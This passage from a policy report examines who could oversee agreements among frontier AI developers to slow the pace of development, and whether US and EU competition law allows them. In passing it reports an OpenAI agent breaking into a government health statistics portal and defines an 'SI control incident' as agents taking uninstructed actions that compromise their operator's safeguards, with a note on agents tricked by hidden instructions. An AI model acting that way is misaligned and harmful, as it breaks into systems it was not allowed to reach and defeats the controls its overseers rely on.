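This version resembles FINRA less closely. US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, and the SEC approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. A developer that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave. Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers the authority would have.

Expulsion, the usual penalty in a club, could even reward the expelled developer. If Birch and Cedar expelled Alder from a pacing agreement, Alder would be free to develop AI as fast as it liked. By contrast, a brokerage firm that FINRA expels loses the right to do most of its business.

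### The US government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of NIST, tests models for the US government. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse to do.

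The centre can also define terms. On 16 October, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, it and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. By then the administration had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", and the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's rules or safeguards. If an attacker tricks an agent with a hidden instruction, the agent's action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition.

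That precision helps with incidents like the one at Hugging Face but not with a breach of a pacing rule. If Alder's engineers tell their model to work on its successor too early, the model is following instructions, so no control incident has occurred.

CAISI is a poor candidate for judge at present. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months as director, and that the head of NIST has run the centre since then. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) adds that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings, and a developer out of favour with the White House would fear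 that they could make its findings harsher.

The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, if the figure in Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* is right. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year in evaluation through its partnership with Accenture, twenty times as much. Because the testing agreements are voluntary, the centre cannot stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly in the tests.

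### Private verifiers with a licence

A government could instead license private organisations to judge developers. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve such organisations for renewable three-year terms. Each would submit a plan for keeping risk acceptably low in the models it certifies. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that had it could use it as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

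Under this arrangement, a developer that lost its certificate would also lose its legal protection, a penalty the voluntary bodies lack. The verifiers could also hire specialists at private-sector salaries. But if each verifier writes its own plan, Alder's verifier might count error correction as helping to build a successor while Birch's might not, and the two companies would then have different rules under the same name.

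Competition between verifiers also pushes standards down. If a strict verifier approves 60% of models on the first attempt and a lenient one approves 95%, developers will choose the lenient one, and the strict one will have to relax its standards or close. The attorney general could revoke a verifier's licence, but only after noticing that it was too lenient, which may not happen until there is an accident. For a pacing agreement, the state or the developers jointly would need to set one definition and assign the verifier, so that no company could choose the one most likely to approve its models.

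The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would base a developer's duties on what its system can do. Whoever tests the system would in effect decide which companies the law covers, so a lenient tester could exempt a developer altogether.

### Developers outside the agreement

No voluntary body has attracted every frontier developer. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. According to 李, the three founders expected Meta and many developers of open-weight models to stay out of the first round of evaluations.

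Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, by the ChinaTalk estimate given earlier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Suppose the members of an agreement slow to half their former speed while outsiders continue at full speed from 6.5 months behind. After *t* months the members have made *t*/2 months of progress, so the outsiders catch up when *t* = *t*/2 + 6.5, which is after 13 months. In general, with a lead of *L* months and members moving at a fraction *s* of full speed, it takes *L*/(1 − *s*) months:

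| Members' speed | Months until outsiders catch up from 6.5 months behind | From 13.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of full speed | 26 | 54 |
| 50% | 13 | 27 |
| 25% | 9 | 18 |

The real catch-up times are probably longer, because outsiders would have less to copy and Chinese developers are short of chips. An American outsider with plenty of chips could catch up much sooner. If Cedar were two months behind and stayed out of the agreement while members slowed to half speed, it would catch up in four months.

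An agreement that lasts more than a few months needs someone to track outsiders and adjust the pace. Anthropic's policy of delaying dangerous AI only while it has a significant lead serves the same purpose, but Anthropic judges its own lead. A shared body could make that judgement for all members, so none could use a vague report of a foreign breakthrough as an excuse to resume.

Open-weight models are the hardest to bring under any of these bodies. Nobody can recall them after a bad finding, so they have to be judged before release. Hassabis wants his tests to cover frontier models from every country, open or closed. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit theirs. Exclusion from the American market would deter a company that wants to sell there, and a law could stop American cloud companies from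 hosting an untested model, but neither measure would stop people elsewhere from running the model. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues instead that broad access makes AI more secure than technical barriers do.

If membership depends on a benchmark score, a start-up joins automatically once its model scores high enough, but under rules its competitors wrote. The body's founders would also choose the benchmarks used to decide who needs a test. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry this could become a barrier to rivals, especially those with open models.

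### The regulatory-capture objection

David Sacks similarly objects to Amodei's plan on the grounds that only large developers can absorb the fixed costs. If tests, audits and security cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as Anthropic's proposed law would through a financial test. At the test's $500 million revenue threshold, the same $20 million is 4% of revenue, which is burdensome but hardly prohibitive. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities unless their models reach the frontier.

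An agreement that exempts small companies leaves out any that have dangerous models, and better algorithms will make such companies more common. Basing the exemption on capability instead would bring those companies in, but it would also bring back Sacks's problem, because they would have to pay for the tests. Developers could solve this by paying for tests from a common fund, with each company contributing in proportion to its revenue. Suppose Alder earns $40 billion, Birch $19.9 billion and Cedar $100 million, and testing all three costs $60 million. Each company would pay 0.1% of its revenue, which for Cedar is $100,000.

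Sharing the cost answers only part of the objection. Large developers could still write rules that suit their own methods, and those that pay the most into the fund may expect the most influence over it. Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping industry money away from the people who write the standards, which protects against this better than a size limit does.

Sacks's argument is also weaker against limits on pace than against paperwork. A 60-day wait before a new frontier model can do research does not slow a company behind the frontier, and gives it time to catch up. The wait becomes a burden when that company is about to overtake the leader, because it must then wait too. Incumbents would gain more from a rule that let them continue under past approvals while a newcomer waited for its first.

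### Three arrangements compared

These bodies fall into three broad types. The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority are industry clubs. Hassabis's original proposal is a club with government backing. The third type is a statutory regulator, a public agency whose powers come from legislation, such as the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia announced a dedicated AI safety regulator in November, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal, and that legislation is due in early 2027.

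| Task | Industry club | Club backed by government | Statutory regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define terms | Quickly, but in words that suit the members | Quickly, if the supervising agency agrees | Slowly, usually after public consultation |
| Receive confidential information | Only what members choose to give | What the law or a contract guarantees | What it can legally demand |
| Judge a case | A panel whose ruling members can ignore | An independent panel, with appeal to the agency | Officials, with appeal to the courts |
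| Publish reasons | If the members consent | As a condition of government backing | Usually a legal duty, with secrets removed |
| Revise the rule | Within months | Within months | Often years, if the legislature must act |
| Respond to a breach | Criticism or expulsion | Fines or loss of market access | Fines, orders to stop or loss of market access |
| Bind outsiders | No | Yes, if the law makes membership compulsory | Yes, where it has jurisdiction |

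An industry club could start soonest. It might be enough in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to comply if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by defecting unless it fears a penalty. A statutory regulator can impose a penalty, but only where its law applies. Australia could fine a company that sells there, but it could hardly stop a training run in Texas. The frontier developers that endorsed pacing are mostly American, so the decisive regulator would have to be American.

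An industry body with government backing can act quickly and enforce its rules, provided the agency supervising it is competent and independent. FINRA works under an established regulator that has its own staff and legal powers. The obvious supervisor for a similar AI body today would be CAISI, which has no permanent head and no clear distance from the White House. According to 李, some of those planning the new body want it to add tests because they doubt that CAISI has enough resources. CAISI would then know less than the body it supervised, and would find it harder to notice when that body judged a developer too leniently.

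Amodei wants a federal agency that can block model releases from the day it opens, while Hassabis would start with voluntary tests, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). One reason to start with voluntary tests is that early tests will make mistakes, and a false alarm that blocks a model costs its developer a great deal. But voluntary arrangements do not reliably become compulsory. The plan in Hassabis's essay had lost even its federal oversight within about ten weeks of publication.

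A law could give the body the power to issue temporary stop-work orders from the start. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless a public agency confirmed it, much as emergency changes to the compute ceiling would lapse under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A mistaken order would delay Alder's work by a month at most, and the body could act before the model had done much work on its successor. The agency would need enough expert staff to review an order within those 30 days, or the order would lapse and dangerous work would resume.

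## Whether competition law allows such an agreement

Alder must stop work for 30 days if a government agency orders it to, but it may be breaking the law if it agrees with Birch and Cedar that all three will stop. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, keeps rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a pacing agreement would make them compete less on speed.

### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

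Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost every business deal, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in its analysis of pacing agreements. A plaintiff must therefore show that rivals made an agreement and that it was unreasonable.

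The agreement need not be in writing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual under which a "meeting of the minds" between two competitors is enough. But similar behaviour is not an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so. Alder and Birch have no agreement if Birch reads about Alder's 14-day wait and adopts one too, but they do if Alder promises to keep waiting as long as Birch does and Birch accepts.

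A company can face an antitrust case for offering to coordinate with a rival, even if it makes the offer in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, which had used a public call with investors to tell its only rival how the two could end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. They condemn some kinds *per se*, meaning without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, which almost always harm buyers. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved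 those benefits with less harm.

The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win damages receive three times their loss, so an agreement that cost customers $100 million could cost the companies $300 million.

### Why a safety motive is not a defence by itself

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument much like the one for pacing. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself on the grounds that competition was too dangerous.

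Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient with AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products. That strengthens the moral case for pacing, but it may not help much in court, because courts applying the rule of reason weigh effects on competition, not harm to bystanders. Developers would have a stronger defense if they argued that their agreement helps competition work. For example, customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and a common test would let companies compete on safety. This argument supports shared testing much better than it supports a shared limit on the pace of development.

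### Five kinds of coordination

No court has yet ruled on an agreement of this kind among AI developers, so the right-hand column is a forecast:

| Coordination | Example | Likely treatment in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Birch warns Alder about a new jailbreak | Rule of reason, or exempt if it concerns a cyberattack |
| Common test methods | All three use the same biology test | Rule of reason |
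| Common minimum for testing | Nobody releases a model before running that test | Rule of reason, if each company decides what to do about the result |
| Joint waiting period | Nobody uses a new model for research for 60 days | Uncertain, with a serious risk of outright condemnation |
| Joint cap on compute or capability | Nobody trains a model with more than 10^27 FLOP | Probably outright condemnation |

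When developers share threat information, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do, none of them gives up any freedom to compete. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts exchanges about cyberattacks from antitrust law, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Sharing information about an attempt to steal model weights would fall within the exemption, but sharing a discovery that a model can help make a biological weapon probably would not. The main antitrust risk is that a warning includes commercial details. Alder needs to know how the jailbreak works, but not when Birch will release its next model or what it will charge.

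In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Common test methods resemble ordinary technical standards, which rivals in many industries write together. A standard can still break the law if companies use it to keep out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited new members to vote against plastic conduit at a standards meeting, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to them. Leading developers would run a similar risk if they designed a test that open-weight models could not pass.

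A common minimum for testing goes further, because it adds a step that every company must complete before release. Each company can still test as fast as it likes and decide what to do with the results. The legal risk rises if the companies also promise not to sell a model that fails, because they are then agreeing to withhold a product.

A joint waiting period directly restricts how companies develop their products. The Justice Department challenged a similar restriction in 1969, when it sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls and to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. The companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the agreement was legal. Developers could argue that a 60-day wait limits research, not sales, and that judges should not condemn outright a kind of agreement they have little experience with. The Supreme Court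 has sometimes accepted the second argument. But research helps produce the better models that customers later buy, so a plaintiff could still call the wait a restriction of future output.

A joint cap comes closest to a classic restriction of output. Training compute is an input, so a cap on it resembles an agreement among steelmakers to burn less coal. A cap on capability limits the quality of the product itself.

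Only some numbers create this problem. "At least 500 questions in the biology test" describes the test without restricting the product, but "at least 60 days of testing" sets the earliest date on which anyone can release a model. Replacing the number with a principle does not remove the problem. If Alder, Birch and Cedar promise one another to "take adequate time", a court could still treat that as an agreement to slow down, though it would be harder to prove what they had agreed. Holland & Knight advises that a court would see a promise to "jointly invest in safety research", with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

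The monitored norm for Alder, Birch and Cedar lies between a testing standard and a waiting period. A bad finding stops only the company that built the model, which is an advantage over coordinated pausing, where one company's failed test also stops the others. Felstead considers a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct contract among rivals, but warns that stopping every company after one fails would still work like a joint restriction of output. Even under the monitored norm, the three companies would have promised one another not to use their best models for some research until an evaluator approves.

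Felstead also points out that the same commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective prove that the companies made an agreement. Developers could reduce the legal risk by leaving these out, but then they would have little reason to trust one another.

### What the cooperative research statute protects

Congress has already relaxed antitrust law for some joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a narrower statute in 1984, requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. In some cases, the court can order a losing plaintiff to pay the partners' legal costs.

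The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Alder and Birch could therefore sign a contract to build a shared biology test, notify the agencies, and be fairly safe. Felstead notes that the protection applies to people "making or performing a contract", so an informal arrangement might not qualify.

The Act does not protect agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their products. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the partners need the restriction to protect the venture's secrets. If Alder and Birch added a clause that forbade releasing models that fail their test, or one that required a 60-day wait before using new models for research, the Act probably would not cover it.

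In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that write technical standards. To qualify, they must follow open and balanced procedures and allow appeals, which might be difficult for the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to found. Even if the authority qualified, the extension would protect only the authority itself, not the companies taking part in it.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

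On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* seek to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order ending the agreement.

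Price-fixing cases often depend on secret emails. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that this complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that the plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Most of their evidence has an innocent explanation too:

| Evidence | What the plaintiffs infer | Another explanation |
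|---|---|---|
| July statement signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | They wanted to escape the pressure of competition | They were asking for government action, which companies may do together |
| Amodei's essay of 12 September | An offer | A policy proposal with no figure or start date |
| Approving replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis that day | Acceptance | Support for an idea, in which Altman committed OpenAI only to embedded evaluators |
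| Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver | He knew the coordination was legally risky | He wanted legal clarity before anyone coordinated |
| OpenAI's disclosure on 15 September of joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Private coordination had already begun | The companies were working on safety, not pace |

The companies' behaviour since then does not clearly support the plaintiffs' case. Anthropic and Google kept releasing stronger models, and OpenAI had its own reasons for pausing. But an agreement can violate Section 1 even if nobody carries it out. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about the companies' private talks, which might show a firmer commitment than the public statements do, or no commitment.

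The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Subscription prices did not rise, so they argue that customers now pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million a year, or $360 million after tripling. The $1 would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs also concede that the effect has not yet reached the products, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

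The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or that AI companies must move as fast as possible. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them calling Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Each company could slow down alone, and the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This distinction follows Section 1 closely, but in a prisoner's dilemma no company would slow down alone, so only a government could slow them all down.

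The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. That ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal. The first case conference is due on 23 December.

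On 12 November, non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). If the court ordered this, the companies could stop together without an agreement, because each would be obeying the court.

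### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks among the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

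Altman and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which companies can do through tests and outside evaluators. Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of AI development. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that two former antitrust officials, Alvaro Bedoya of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, agree that companies need no exemption to work together on safety. The column also reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint testing lawful but sees the rule of reason as a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation.

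The White House accord did not give its signatories any immunity, even though President Trump brought several of the defendants together to sign it. His administration could promise not to sue over a pacing agreement, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still do so. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could offer more protection. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow the agreed terms gain a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is less clear that the law would cover an agreement to hold research back, and Trump has shown little interest in slowing AI.

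Felstead has proposed several ways to make the law clearer, the quickest of which is new guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. He wants the new guidelines to include a safe harbour, a description of safety work that the agencies will not challenge. The old guidelines had safe harbours for groups with no more than 20% of a market and for joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. An agreement that included all the frontier developers would fail both tests, so the new safe harbour would need a different basis.

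Developers could also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement, a procedure known as a business review. This could be useful for a shared testing programme, but a favourable answer, like guidelines, would not bind private plaintiffs. The subscribers could have filed *Buist* even if the department had approved the talks.

Only Congress could remove that risk generally. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests two changes. One would extend the cooperative research statute to pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. This change would suit the monitored norm better than it would suit a permanent cap on compute. The other would exempt sharing information about AI risks from antitrust law, much as the 2015 cybersecurity law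 exempts sharing information about cyberattacks. It would protect a warning from Birch to Alder, but not necessarily a promise to slow down.

Companies could also use any exemption to hide ordinary collusion. Suppose Alder and Birch agree to delay their next models by 60 days for safety and quietly use the time to sell old models at high prices. The agencies would need to see the safety evidence for the delay and be able to end the delay. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute addresses part of this problem. It would exempt information-sharing about the risks of frontier models but let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

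Felstead believes the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because a company that obeys a legal requirement is not conspiring with its rivals. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

### The same agreement under EU law

Developers that sell in the European Union must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint cap on capability would limit technical development, so developers would struggle to argue that the article did not apply. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

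Article 101 leaves more room to consider public benefits than Section 1 does. Even a serious restriction can qualify for an exemption if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. An agreement on minimum safety testing might qualify on similar grounds. A joint slowdown would be harder to justify, because the companies would have to prove a benefit that depends on uncertain forecasts of catastrophe and show that a milder restriction would not be enough.

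The European Commission has punished rivals for agreeing to limit technical progress. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Among other things, they had coordinated the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that reduces harmful emissions. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the opening used to fill the tank.
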